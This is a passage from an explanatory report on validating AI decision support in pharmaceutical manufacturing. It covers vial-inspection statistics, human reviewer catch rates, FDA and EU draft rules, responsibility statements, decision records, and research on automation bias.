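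This example still assumes that the inspector looks as carefully at a vial marked "accept" as at an unmarked one. If the mark makes the inspector less attentive, the catch rate will be even lower. The inspector and the model also make the same errors more often when the inspector sees only the photograph that the model used, because it doesn't show a crack on the far side of the glass. This is a good reason to have inspectors turn the vial by hand, which gives them information that the model lacks.

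### False rejects

The same arithmetic applies to good vials. The model in the earlier table wrongly rejected 198 of them. Suppose the inspector restores 70% of these and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the good vials that the model accepted. The line then loses about 108 good vials instead of 198, and the joint specificity rises from 98% to 98.9%.

Firms should measure the catch rate separately for good and defective vials. Suppose the inspector restores 139 of the 198 good vials that the model rejected but catches only 1 of the 5 defective vials that it accepted. The overall catch rate is 69% (140 of 203), even though four of the five defective vials got through. An inspector who restores vials readily will save many good ones but may also wrongly accept more defective ones.

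### How much a small test can show

A test with fewer defective vials leaves more uncertainty about the model's sensitivity. If a firm tests the model on 20 defective vials and it finds 19, the measured sensitivity is 95%. But the exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 0.75 to 0.999, so the model could miss almost no defects or about a quarter of them. If the firm tests 100 defective vials and the model finds 95, the interval narrows to about 0.89 to 0.98.

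Even the larger test does not prove that the model matches inspectors who detect 90% of defects on their own, because the lower end of the interval is just under 0.90. With 190 of 200 defects detected, the lower end rises to about 0.91. The number of good vials does not affect these intervals, so a firm that reports testing 10,000 vials may still know little about sensitivity if only 20 were defective.

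Human review can make up for some of this uncertainty, but only if the firm has good evidence of the catch rate. To raise the joint sensitivity to 0.90, the inspector would need a catch rate of about 0.66 after the test with 20 defects, but only about 0.27 after the test with 100 defects. These figures assume the worst plausible sensitivity after each test and a wrongful override rate of 2%.

The firm also needs to test the catch rate. The model made only one error on the 20 defective vials, so the firm has seen the inspector handle wrong advice about a defect at most once. If the firm collects 20 such errors and the inspector catches 16, the exact interval for the catch rate is about 0.56 to 0.94, which is too wide to show that the rate is at least 0.66. If the inspector catches 40 out of 50, the lower end is about 0.66, which is only just enough. The firm used 80 fewer defective vials in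 the model test, but it now needs about 50 cases of wrong advice to justify the smaller test. Taking the worst plausible value for both rates is cautious, but a less cautious calculation would still need a measured catch rate.

The better argument for human review is that an attentive inspector may notice defects that nobody thought to include in the test, such as flakes coming off the inside of the glass. A larger test with the same kinds of crack does not prepare the model for such faults. This advantage of human review is real but difficult to quantify, and it disappears if the inspector glances only at the mark.

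For deviations, a small test may be unavoidable. A site that records ten critical deviations a year would need ten years to collect 100 of them, and its procedures would probably change in the meantime. It could add old cases from other sites only if their reports are similar enough to its own. The firm may therefore have no practical alternative to relying on its reviewers, which gives it more reason to find out how often they correct a classification that is too low.

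### The unaided baseline

The "no decrease" rule in clause 4.3 requires a baseline for how well inspectors perform without the model. Production records show how many vials the inspectors rejected but not how many defective ones they accepted, so the firm has to measure the baseline by giving inspectors vials of known condition, at the usual pace and under the usual lighting. It should do this before the model goes live, while inspectors are still used to working without advice. The result is an estimate. If inspectors detect 90 of 100 defective vials, the exact 95% confidence interval for their true sensitivity is about 0.82 to 0.95.

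The draft leaves open whether the rule applies to the model alone or to the joint result, which can determine whether a firm may use a model. A model with a sensitivity of 0.85 would fail on its own against the old process's baseline of 0.90. If the inspector caught 80% of the model's misses and wrongly overrode 2% of its correct detections, the joint sensitivity would be 0.953. Applying the rule to the model alone would therefore block an improvement. A firm with such a model would have to argue that the inspector's decision with the model's advice, not the model alone, replaces the inspector's unaided decision.

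An inspector and a model together can meet the baseline even if the inspector adds nothing. The pair with a joint sensitivity of 0.946 exceeds the baseline of 0.90 but performs slightly worse than the model alone. To detect this, a firm needs results for the inspector alone, the model alone and the two together.

### A three-arm test

A three-arm test compares the model alone, inspectors alone, and inspectors with the model's advice on similar cases. The firm prepares two sets of vials of known condition, balanced for vial size and for type and severity of defect. Half of the inspectors judge the first set with the model's advice and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. No inspector sees the same vial twice, and a difference in difficulty between the sets does not favour either inspector arm. The model classifies every vial. In the arm with advice, the system records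 the model's mark and the inspector's decision for each vial, so the firm can calculate the catch rate and the wrongful override rate directly.

The cases need to be new to the inspectors as well as to the model. If an inspector remembers a vial from a training course, the firm would be measuring memory instead of the ability to spot defects. The screen, the time per vial and the instructions should match those on the line. Several inspectors from different shifts should take part, because a thousand decisions by one person reveal little about their colleagues. If many inspectors judge the same few vials, the simple intervals above will be too narrow, and a statistician should account for the repeated use of people and vials.

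The hardest part is obtaining enough wrong advice. A model with a sensitivity of 95% misses only 50 of 1,000 defective vials, and few firms will have 1,000 suitable vials. A firm can add vials that the model is known to miss, or it can deliberately display a false "accept" mark on defective vials. False marks are cheaper but can mislead. In the earlier example, the inspector alone finds almost all obvious cracks but only 60% of faint ones, so putting the false marks on obvious cracks would make the measured catch rate much too high. The firm should therefore put them on the kinds of defect that the model really misses.

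Adding difficult vials distorts the overall result because the test then contains more model errors than normal production would. To correct for this, the firm can estimate the model's sensitivity from a representative set of defects, estimate the catch rate and the wrongful override rate from the enriched set, and combine them using the joint-sensitivity formula. It should check the rates by subgroup, because an average over obvious and faint cracks applies only to that mixture.

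Inspectors may also behave differently in a test where wrong advice is far more common than on the line. Mixing the wrong marks among many ordinary vials only partly solves this, because a realistic share of wrong "accept" marks would be about one in 1,900. The catch rate in such a test is probably closer to what inspectors can achieve when alert than to what they achieve during routine work.

Before the test, the firm should approve a plan with acceptance criteria for the pair, such as a joint sensitivity at least equal to the baseline and a catch rate above the break-even point. The draft already calls for such a plan for the model, and firms would have to document and investigate any failure to meet the criteria or to use all the test data.

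### What experiments found about human-AI pairs

Many experiments, mostly outside manufacturing, have compared the performance of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, including only studies that reported results for all three. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

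On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over people alone was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The loss relative to the better of the two was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. The pair outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The average loss was 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as accepting or rejecting a vial.

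Two tasks from one of the included studies, which used the same design and an AI with 73% accuracy, illustrate the pattern. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

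Applying the joint-performance formula to overall accuracy gives the minimum rates at which people corrected the AI's errors or wrongly overrode its correct answers. In the bird task, accuracy rose from 73% for the AI alone to 90% with human review, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also made any wrongful overrides. In the hotel task, they must have wrongly overridden at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

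Drug manufacturers should treat the averages as a record of past results. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and their participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that laboratory tasks may not represent practical use and that results varied widely between studies. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how a trained inspector will perform on a particular line. The dependence on relative skill is likely to hold for longer because it agrees with the arithmetic above, in which a strong model leaves reviewers few errors to correct and many correct outputs that they could wrongly overturn.

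In the same study, neither explanations nor displayed confidence scores significantly changed the pairs' results on average. A firm that adds heat maps to help its inspectors should therefore measure whether the catch rate improves rather than assume it does.

If the model is better than the inspectors, the experiments support letting it decide alone, at least where accuracy is the only concern. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the human-model pair with people alone can be the right test when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. This is sometimes the case in drug manufacturing, for example where the quality unit must approve a record. On a vial line, a firm may be free to automate inspection fully, but it can make that decision only after testing the model thoroughly. A test in which the model finds 19 of 20 defects is too small to show whether it is better or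 worse than inspectors who detect 90%.

### Whether a human reviewer lowers the model's risk

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, proposes a general method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. It covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including those used in manufacturers' decisions under GMP. It excludes drug discovery and internal efficiency tools that do not affect patients, drug quality or study results.

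The method has seven steps. The firm defines the question the model helps to answer, then the model's context of use, meaning its exact role and any other evidence the firm will consider. The firm then assesses the model's risk, plans how to establish that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The higher the risk, the stricter the acceptance criteria and the more detailed the documentation should be.

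Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, taking its probability into account. Adding a human reviewer could lower the model's influence but not the decision consequence, because the firm rates the consequence without regard to how it uses the model.

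In the FDA's manufacturing example, an AI vision system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of a wrong answer is high because an underfilled vial can lead to medication errors. But the model's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures the volume of a representative sample from each batch before release, so the overall risk is medium. In a second example, from a clinical trial, a model alone determines which participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong answer are high.

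In the vial example, a separate measurement lowers the model's influence, with no human reviewer involved. A person who approves the output does not necessarily have the same effect. An inspector who turns each vial in the light contributes other evidence, but a reviewer who sees only the model's mark contributes almost none, whatever the procedure calls the review. Most real cases lie in between, because the inspector examines the vial but already knows what the model suggests. The catch rate is a practical measure of how much the inspector's own evidence counts. If the inspector almost never corrects a wrong "accept", the model effectively decides, and the firm should rate its influence as high.

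The separate sample measurement in the FDA's example would probably reveal a filling needle that underfills every vial, but it could easily miss a few underfilled vials scattered through a large batch. For scattered errors, an inspector who examines every vial may reduce the model's influence more than a sample does. Before claiming that a model has low influence, a firm should therefore identify which of the model's errors the additional evidence could detect.

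In its comments on Annex 22, ISPE suggested that the EMA consider a graduated risk model such as the FDA's. This would suit decision support better than the European division into critical and non-critical uses, because firms could justify gradual reductions in testing. But it would also make firms' claims about the human reviewer more important, which would give them an incentive to overstate how independent the review is.

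The FDA's web page still labelled the framework a draft, "not for implementation", in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early November. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reports that the agency has since added guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing to its plans. That guidance could address how far human review can reduce the testing a firm must do. In the Purolea letter, the FDA demanded that the quality unit clear every output of an AI agent, but did not promise lighter testing in return.

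## Documenting the operator's responsibility and decisions

A firm that relies on a quality reviewer to correct a deviation model needs to explain to the reviewer, in a responsibility statement, what that involves. It also needs to record each decision so that an inspector or investigator can later see what the reviewer decided and on what basis.

### What the statement has to settle

Draft Annex 22 would require a statement of the operator's responsibility only where a firm has reduced its testing of the model, and the draft does not specify what the statement should contain. However, firms already have a more general duty under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which states that everyone involved with computerised systems should have "defined responsibilities". This would include a reviewer who acts on a model's advice every day, so the statement is worth writing whatever happens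 to the draft.

A firm could cover the deviation example in one sentence: "The reviewer verifies the output and is responsible for the final classification." This makes the reviewer responsible without specifying how to verify the output. The reviewer could reread the report that the model has already read, or look up the cold store's history. Only the history would show that the store drifted above its limit twice last month. If the classification later proves wrong, the firm can argue that the reviewer failed to verify it, whatever the reviewer did.

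A useful statement of responsibility begins with the decision the reviewer owns. That decision isn't always obvious. The deviation tool in Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online case proposed content for the corrective and preventive actions as well as a classification. If one click approves both, the reviewer becomes responsible for the actions too. Judging that a forty-minute temperature rise is minor takes different knowledge from judging whether a new door seal will prevent another.

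The statement should then list the evidence to examine besides the AI output, including at least one source the model did not use. It should base overrides on that evidence, not on the model's confidence score, because a wrong output can have a high score. It should also include a rule for doubtful cases and name someone to whom the reviewer can refer cases they should not decide alone.

A reviewer who has the authority to stop the model may be technically unable to switch it off. The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* would bar people who do GMP work from having administrator rights in the systems they use. The firm therefore has to provide a stop function within the reviewer's own screen or name someone who must act on the reviewer's decision.

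A statement for the deviation example could read as follows. The times and limits are invented.

> The quality reviewer decides whether a storage deviation is minor, major or critical, using the model's proposal as advice, but does not approve corrective actions at this step. Before deciding, the reviewer reads the deviation report, opens the temperature log for the whole event, checks the product's approved storage limits and searches the past twelve months for deviations in the same store. If this evidence supports a different class from the one proposed, the reviewer changes it, whatever the confidence score. If the evidence leaves two classes open, the reviewer chooses the more serious one. The reviewer passes the case to the quality manager if temperature data are missing, if the product is outside the model's approved use or if production disputes the class. The batch stays on hold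 until the quality manager decides. The reviewer may classify any case without the model, and may suspend the model for all cases by calling the model owner, who must switch it off within an hour and needs the quality unit's approval to restart it. The work plan allows 45 minutes per case and at most eight cases a day, but the reviewer may take longer when a case needs it. The reviewer is not responsible for the model's design, its training data, a gradual loss of accuracy or errors visible only across many cases, but reports any suspected problems of this kind to the model owner.

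Someone other than the reviewer can check most of this, whereas the phrase "verifies the output" gives them nothing comparable to check. A system log can show whether the reviewer opened the temperature log, and the work plan shows how many cases arrived that day.

Under the rule for doubtful cases, reviewers will class some minor deviations as major, and staff will spend time on unnecessary investigations. A firm may accept this because classing a deviation too low is more dangerous. But if reviewers start to raise the class of nearly every deviation, the serious ones will wait in the same queue as the trivial ones, and the firm will have to define the classes more precisely.

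The statement for the vial line would be shorter. The inspector decides whether to accept or reject a single vial after turning it by hand under the inspection light, and rejects it if still unsure after a second look. The inspector may stop the belt without asking the shift supervisor. This authority means little if the supervisor then questions every stop in front of the team, but that is a problem for management to handle outside the document.

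### Where the statement belongs

The firm needs to include the statement, or a reference to it, in four documents. One is the description of intended use, which informs the people who plan and approve the model test. Under the draft, a firm must approve this description before acceptance testing starts, so it would have to decide by then what evidence reviewers will see and how much time they will have. If reviewers get 45 minutes per case in the test but 15 in routine work, the test doesn't show how well they perform with less time.

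The full statement belongs in the procedure because the reviewer uses that document at work. The job description should state the reviewer's authority to hold a batch or suspend the model, since a reviewer in dispute with a production manager may need to cite something more authoritative than a work instruction. The training record should show which version of the statement the reviewer learned and when. The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), the current GMP chapter on documentation, already calls for firms to keep records of training and of checks that it was effective.

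Four copies of the same text will diverge over time. It is safer to keep the full wording in the procedure and have the other documents refer to it by version number. Otherwise the firm may shorten the review time in the procedure but leave the old one in the intended use statement, and an inspector who compares the two will quickly find the mismatch.

### Who answers for the rest

Everything the statement excludes needs another owner. The following allocation fits the deviation example. It draws on the drafts and the current rules, but none of them sets it out in this form.

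| Role | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Operator (the quality reviewer) | Classifying each case on the evidence named in the statement, recording the decision and reporting suspected model faults |
| Process expert | An adequate description of intended use and suitable acceptance criteria for the model |
| Quality unit | Approving the procedure, the statement and any change to them, and checking that reviewers follow them |
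| Qualified Person | Certifying the batch, with good grounds for relying on the people and systems behind the records |
| Model owner | The model's accuracy in use, changes in its input data, version control and suspension |
| Supplier | Whatever the contract assigns, such as notice of known faults and new versions |

The rules do not use the term "model owner". The current Annex 11 defines a process owner, who is responsible for the business process, and a system owner, who is responsible for the system's availability, maintenance and data security. Neither is clearly responsible for noticing that a model has become less accurate. Clauses 10.3 and 10.4 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22 would require firms to monitor the model's performance and its input data, but they do not assign this work to anyone. A firm could give it to the process owner, if that person can read the monitoring results and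 has the power to take the model out of use.

Suppliers are responsible to the firm, which is responsible to the regulator. Under the current Annex 11, a firm must have a formal agreement with any outside party that provides or maintains a system, clearly stating that party's responsibilities, and should treat its own IT department the same way. Under the PIC/S draft of Annex 11, a firm would remain fully responsible even when it relies on a vendor's testing. It would have to be able to explain the documentation from its own site, with the vendor's help if necessary. Contracts with service providers would have to cover support during inspections and the chance to test new versions before release. The chance to test may be the most valuable term for a firm that buys its deviation model as an online service, because the provider could otherwise replace the model with one the firm had not tested.

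The PIC/S draft of *Chapter 4* likewise makes the firm accountable for the integrity of records produced or processed with AI.

The packaging-site error in Bhandari's case shows why the allocation of responsibility matters, because the reviewers could not have prevented it. Under the table above, the process expert would be responsible for an intended use that did not exclude packaging, or the quality unit for letting the site start without a formal change. The model owner would be responsible for not comparing results by site sooner. The client's stricter change control assigns the duty to people who can carry it out.

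In the deviation example, the reviewer belongs to the quality unit, which also approves the procedure and checks whether reviewers follow it. The firm should therefore have someone other than the reviewer examine the decision records. Similarly, the draft Annex 11 would require people not directly involved in the work to review audit trails, the automatic logs of who did what in a system.

The time allowed for each case depends on staffing, which may be outside the control of all six roles. The same draft makes senior management responsible for allocating appropriate resources, so a manager who sets the workload should approve the time given in the statement.

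### What the Qualified Person certifies

The Qualified Person certifies that a batch complies with GMP and with its marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the product. The European Commission's Annex 16 distinguishes this from the duty of the licence holder, which is ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. In the cold-store case, the certificate covers the batch of vials, not the model, and the Qualified Person does not have to classify the deviation again.

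AI advice does not change this duty, because the duty is tied to the batch regardless of how the firm produced the information about it. Under Annex 16, a model cannot take over a delegated check because it is neither trained staff nor a third party. The delegate is therefore the reviewer who decides the class. The current Annex 11 also expects any computer system used for batch release to allow only Qualified Persons to certify batches and to identify them by electronic signature. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, likewise concludes that AI can support the decision but cannot currently replace the Qualified Person's scientific judgement or legal accountability.

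AI changes what the Qualified Person needs to know. Annex 16 accepts that Qualified Persons must rely on the firm's quality system, but expects them to have "on-going assurance" that this reliance is well founded. They must also know in detail the steps they take responsibility for, and be able to prove continuous training in technical advances. A Qualified Person who doesn't know that a model proposes the deviation classes can hardly meet these expectations. The assurance could come from a regular summary of how often reviewers correct classes that the model set too low, and from evidence that the model is still validated for the relevant site and product.

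At certification, the release file may list a dozen deviations for one batch. The Qualified Person will probably read the major and critical ones closely and the minor ones quickly. The list should therefore mark each deviation that a model helped to classify and show the model's proposed class beside the final one. The comparison is especially useful where a reviewer lowered the proposed class, because the deviation then receives less investigation.

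Under the current Chapter 4, all records should be available to the Qualified Person. The PIC/S draft adds that they should be available at the time of the release decision, and the draft Annex 11 would extend this to audit trail reviews that directly affect release. A firm that stores the decision record in a vendor's system that the Qualified Person cannot open would struggle to meet either draft.

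Outsourcing makes responsibility harder to document. If a contract site in the EU fills the vials and another site packs them, several Qualified Persons may share responsibility for the batch. Annex 16 requires a formally agreed document that sets out how they divide it, including who assesses the effect of deviations. The contract site may use a deviation model that the certifying Qualified Person doesn't know about, so the agreement should disclose such models and give the certifying Qualified Person access to the decision records.

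### The record of one decision

A good decision record lets someone who was not present reconstruct what the reviewer knew and did. GMP inspectors judge records by the ALCOA data-integrity principles, which require them to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The draft Chapter 4 uses a longer version, ALCOA++, which adds complete, consistent, enduring, available and traceable. "Contemporaneous" means recording events as they happen. The draft extends this to decisions, including "what influenced the decision at that time", which plainly covers a model's advice.

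The 2011 texts of Annex 11 and Chapter 4 apply until their revisions take effect. Both revisions went to consultation with Annex 22, which was still a draft in early November 2026. These two texts now matter mainly for human medicines. According to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*, veterinary medicines have had their own binding GMP regulation since 16 July 2026, with annexes on computerised systems and data integrity.

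None of these texts lists the fields for documenting a decision made with AI advice. The following table shows which principles and provisions support each field, though some of the links are indirect.

| Field | Principles | Texts of 2011 | Drafts of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the model received | Original, complete | Chapter 4: data behind quality decisions count as raw data | Chapter 4, 4.27: same rule |
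| Model version | Attributable, traceable | Annex 11, 10: controlled changes and configuration | Chapter 4, 4.59: identify the person or system that did the task |
| Output and confidence shown | Contemporaneous, complete | Chapter 4: data behind quality decisions count as raw data | Chapter 4, 4.63: record what influenced the decision |
| Operator's own judgement, if made first | Contemporaneous, original | Chapter 4, 4.8: make records when the action happens | Annex 11, 12.2: log events as they happen |
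| Final decision | Accurate, attributable | Chapter 4, 4.29: record conclusions of deviation investigations | Chapter 4, 4.45: same rule |
| Reason for any change | Attributable, traceable | Annex 11, 9, and Chapter 4, 4.9: document the reason for changes | Annex 11, 12.2: system prompts for the reason |
| Identity and time | Attributable, contemporaneous | Annex 11, 12.4 and 14: identify the operator, with date and time | Annex 11, 11.1, 12.2 and 13.6: personal account, user and role, time |

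The European Commission requires firms to treat as raw data at least all data on which they base quality decisions. If the reviewer relied on the model's proposal, the proposal is part of that data, and under current rules the firm should already be keeping it along with the final class.

Draft Annex 22 would require the system to log confidence scores during testing, where applicable, but does not repeat this requirement for daily use. The firm should still record any score the reviewer sees, because it may influence their decision. For example, a proposed classification of "minor" may influence the reviewer more with a score of 0.97 than with 0.55.

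The following example uses invented details for the cold-store deviation. To the fields above, it adds one for the other evidence the reviewer examined.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Deviation report, version 2: cold store 3, filled vials, 40 minutes above the 8 °C limit, peak 9.6 °C |
| Model version | 2.3, approved for storage deviations at this site |
| Own judgement before advice | Major, 8 October 2026, 10:21 |
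| Output and confidence shown | Minor, 0.91, displayed at 10:22 |
| Other evidence examined | Temperature log opened at 10:06; storage limits at 10:11; deviation history at 10:14 |
| Final decision | Major |
| Reason for differing from the model | The store also exceeded its limit on 11 and 23 September. The model's input does not include earlier events |
| Identity and time | Maria Keller, quality reviewer; meaning of signature "classified by"; 8 October 2026, 10:34, Central European Summer Time |

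An investigator can reconstruct the case from these entries without interviewing the reviewer. The reviewer's reason is specific enough to check against the store's history. It is also useful to the model owner, because a model without access to earlier events will underrate every recurring fault.

Here the reviewer overrode the model and kept to her first judgement. Suppose instead that she had first chosen "major", then seen the model's "minor" and accepted it. The final class would match the model's proposal, so a record without her first judgement would look like routine agreement. Recording that judgement lets the firm see that the advice changed her mind and ask why. The firm therefore has to design the review step so that the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the advice.

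Software can also make disagreeing with the model more work than agreeing. Under the draft Annex 11, the system would prompt for a reason when a user changes an old value to a new one. If the form opens with the model's proposal of "minor" already filled in, a reviewer who changes it has to type an explanation, while one who accepts it only clicks. If the form opens blank, a reviewer who overrules the model by choosing "major" is making a first entry, which may not trigger a prompt. The firm should therefore have the software compare the final class with the model's proposal and ask for a brief reason whether or not they match.

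The draft would already require a user who acknowledges a critical alarm to comment on why they did so, even though they have changed no data. Asking for a reason when a reviewer accepts a proposed class applies the same idea to AI advice. The reason should name a fact about the event, such as "peak temperature within the product's approved short-term limit", rather than "agree with model", which adds nothing to the record.

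Typed reasons would be impractical on the vial line. The system can save each vial's image, model version, mark and score, along with the inspector's decision, account and time. The inspector might choose a reason code only when overruling the mark. Both versions of Chapter 4 allow automatically generated batch reports to contain only summaries and exceptions where the firm continuously monitors and controls a validated process. A firm could therefore argue that the batch report needs only the totals and overrides, as long as the system keeps the full data.

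When inspectors on a line take turns at one screen, it can be hard to tell who made each decision. The draft Annex 11 would treat shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. If logging in takes a minute, inspectors will be tempted to continue under the previous person's name, which would make any later figures on individual performance wrong. Fast personal login, for instance by fingerprint, would reduce this risk for a comparatively small investment.

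Firms must keep batch documentation until one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is later. By the end of that period, the model will probably be several versions old. A firm could reproduce the output of a static, deterministic model if it had kept the old version, the software around it and the exact input, but storing the output as the reviewer saw it is simpler. The record's fields should also remain searchable, because the PIC/S draft of Chapter 4 would require electronic records to allow trend analysis of quality-critical data. A comparison by site like the one in Bhandari's case would be much slower with scanned forms.

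### Why a bare signature proves little

A signature identifies the signer and the time of signing, and an electronic signature is permanently linked to the record. But it doesn't show how long the signer spent on the cold-store report or whether they opened the temperature log. A reviewer who spends forty minutes on the report leaves the same kind of signature as one who approves the proposed class after eight seconds.

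The drafts would make signatures more informative about roles. The PIC/S draft of Annex 11 would require that it be clear when a user is signing and that the system ask, where applicable, for the signature's meaning, such as "reviewer" or "approver". The draft Chapter 4 would require firms to define each signatory's role and ensure that the person is qualified for it. It also describes a signature as the signatory's "legally binding will". These rules would usefully establish who accepted responsibility, but they would not produce evidence of how well the review was done.

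Timestamps provide limited evidence of whether a reviewer read a report. An approval eight seconds after the report appeared is strong evidence that nobody read it. A long interval is much weaker evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The draft Annex 11 would require an automatic log of "all manual user interactions" in systems where users can change data, but its detailed requirements concern changes. A firm that wants to know which documents a reviewer opened should include this logging in the system's requirements and tell reviewers about it.

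Evidence of review comes mainly from entries that a careless reviewer would struggle to write. The two September dates in the example could only have come from the store's history or from someone who remembered it. Even so, reviewers under pressure can learn to paste a plausible sentence into the reason field. The draft Annex 11 would make checking the reasons for changes a key element of audit trail review, and a colleague who reads fifty records in a row will notice if thirty of them give the same reason. Even a complete record cannot show what share of errors the reviewer catches, so the firm has to test that separately.

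### Whether the paperwork shifts blame onto the operator

A responsibility statement and a signed decision record make it easy to find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

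One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve was closed, and early explanations put much of the blame on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation normally handled, so they had little practice.

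A deviation reviewer could be in a similar position. If the screen shows "minor, 0.91" but not that the model ignores earlier events, the reviewer may reasonably take the score as a judgement on the whole case. Draft Annex 22 adds to the concern because it gives the operator more documented responsibility when less is known about the model's errors. A firm could save money on testing and then use the signed records to defend itself when a wrong classification is discovered.

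Placing accountability on the firm does not remove this danger, because the company may still discipline the reviewer even if a regulator holds the company responsible. Law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, a comment on the Purolea letter, predicts that the FDA will hold both companies and their personnel responsible for compliance. An internal investigation can also stop at "reviewer failed to verify the output", because the empty statement allows that finding in every case.

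The firm should give the reviewer the information, time and authority needed to meet each responsibility. A reviewer can be held responsible for missing a history of temperature drifts only if they can search that history and know that the model does not. They can reasonably be required to examine four sources if they have 45 minutes per case, but not if they have five minutes. If they are meant to guard against a faulty model, they must be able to hold the batch and have the model suspended without a superior's permission. Where the firm can't provide one of these, it should remove the corresponding duty from the statement and control the risk another way, such as by testing the model more.

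The decision record can also protect the reviewer. If the log shows that the history search was down that morning, or that 22 cases arrived when the limit was eight, an investigator has reason to look at management first. Reviewers have this protection only if they can see and copy their own records. The draft Chapter 4 would also have firms consider risks from human factors when protecting data integrity, which gives quality staff a basis for raising workload as a GMP issue.

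Ben Green's criticism is harder to answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people often cannot provide this oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. On this view, a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time may still follow wrong advice, and a better responsibility statement would only make the oversight look more credible.

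Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Drug factories have no equivalent of that public decision, although GMP inspectors can examine the firm's justification. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to factories, because they can test their reviewers on past deviations whose correct class experts have agreed on. Government agencies often have to judge matters that have no answer yet, such as whether someone will commit a crime.

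It follows from Green's argument that the firm should not use the statement to name the reviewer as a safeguard until tests show that reviewers with this information, time and authority correct enough of the model's errors. If reviewers do not, the firm can test and improve the model, change the review step or stop using the tool for that decision. Rewriting the statement to put more responsibility on the reviewer would not change the error rate.

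## Why operators accept wrong AI advice

A quality reviewer may have the temperature log, 45 minutes and the authority to overrule the model, and still approve its incorrect "minor" rating. This is automation bias, which psychologists studied first in simulated cockpits and later mostly in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, includes discounting information that contradicts the automated output in its definition. That part of the definition is open to dispute, because some experiments suggest that people often never look at such information.

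### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead operators to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

On the vial line, an inspector makes a commission error by accepting a cracked vial because the model marked it "accept", although turning the vial would have shown the crack. Rejecting a good vial because the model mistook an air bubble for a particle is also a commission error. If the screen shows only warnings, an inspector makes an omission error by passing a cracked vial unexamined because no warning appeared. The difference may be small in practice, because an inspector who has seen thousands of "accept" marks probably treats the next one much like the absence of a warning.

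In the deviation example, a reviewer makes a commission error by approving "minor" when the store's history supports "major". The reviewer could make an omission error if the tool also listed related events but left out the two earlier temperature drifts, and the reviewer assumed the list was complete. Purolea made a real omission error when it skipped process validation, which its AI agent had never mentioned.

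Omission errors are harder to find afterwards. A decision record can show that the reviewer accepted a proposed class, but it has no entry for a warning that never appeared.

### The founding experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

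Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid detected about 59% of the six unannounced events (missing 2.44 on average), while students without it detected about 97% (missing 0.18). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

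Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 without it, because its help on ordinary events outweighed the harm on the other twelve. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA figures, this is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of all 100 together. A drug manufacturer that measured only overall accuracy would see the improvement but miss the drop in detection of unannounced events.

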